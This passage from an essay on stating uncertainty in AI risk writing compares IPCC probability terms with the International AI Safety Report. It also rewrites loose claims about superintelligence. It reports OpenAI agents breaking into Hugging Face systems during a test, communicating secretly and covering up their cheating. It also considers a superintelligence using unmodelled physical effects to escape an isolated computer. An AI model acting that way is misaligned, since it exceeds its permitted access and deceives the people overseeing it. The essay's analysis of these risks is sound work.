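Publishing a scale only partly solves the problem. David Budescu and his colleagues tested sentences from IPCC reports on thousands of people in 24 countries. Readers tended to interpret the panel's terms as probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numerical range, as in "very likely (greater than 90 per cent)", which takes writers little effort to add.

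### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest equivalent to an IPCC report for AI is the International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition, published in February 2026, mostly expresses uncertainty in ordinary words rather than percentages. For example, it says that slower, steady and faster AI progress up to 2030 are all plausible, and that it remains uncertain whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more.

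On loss of control, the report says that current systems lack the abilities to pose such a risk but are improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagree about how likely it is. This usefully separates what tests have found from what people expect. It also seems fairer to describe a wide disagreement than to publish an average that few experts hold. But "plausible" could mean 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and a reader can't tell from "experts disagree" whether they are evenly split or only a few dissent. The report could have used the IPCC's terms for evidence and agreement without settling on a probability.

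Wording like this also makes it hard to tell what would change the authors' minds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a test. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written after the incident, notes that the agents communicated secretly and covered up their cheating, but that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards it uses in its products. Someone who had read in February that current systems lacked the necessary abilities would not know how far to revise that judgement in July.

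Breakthrough Journal warns that a forecast can give "extinction" a low probability even when something nearly as bad is much more likely. For example, a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND ruled out nuclear war as a route to human extinction because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more.

### Rewriting a loose sentence

Consider this sentence: "A superintelligence could exploit physics we don't understand, so no safeguard can be relied on." It doesn't specify what kind of physics the writer means or how probable she thinks it is. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, she could replace it with this:

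> If somebody builds a superintelligence, there is about a 0.1 per cent chance that it will make an important technology using particles or forces missing from today's theories. We have low confidence in this estimate, and other reasonable assumptions give figures from about 0.01 to 1 per cent. The chance is small because experiments leave little room for new effects strong enough to use, but the figure depends heavily on our guess that there is a 5 per cent chance this argument is seriously wrong. If several laboratories reproduced an effect in ordinary matter that known laws appear to forbid, we would raise the estimate to about 3 per cent.

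The new version separates likelihood from confidence, as ICD 203 requires, and gives the number instead of a word that could mean almost anything below 1 per cent. A critic who trusts Carroll's argument less can change that input and recalculate. The new version also leaves out the conclusion about safeguards, because it doesn't follow from such a low probability.

If the writer was thinking of unmodelled effects, such as stray radio signals, she needs a different statement:

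> A superintelligence that could test designs on real hardware would very probably (more than 90 per cent) find physical effects its designers had left out of their models. We have high confidence in this because much simpler programs had done so by 2002. We have low confidence about whether such effects would help it escape from a well-isolated computer. The best evidence on that would come from repeated attempts by capable systems to get signals out of isolated machines.
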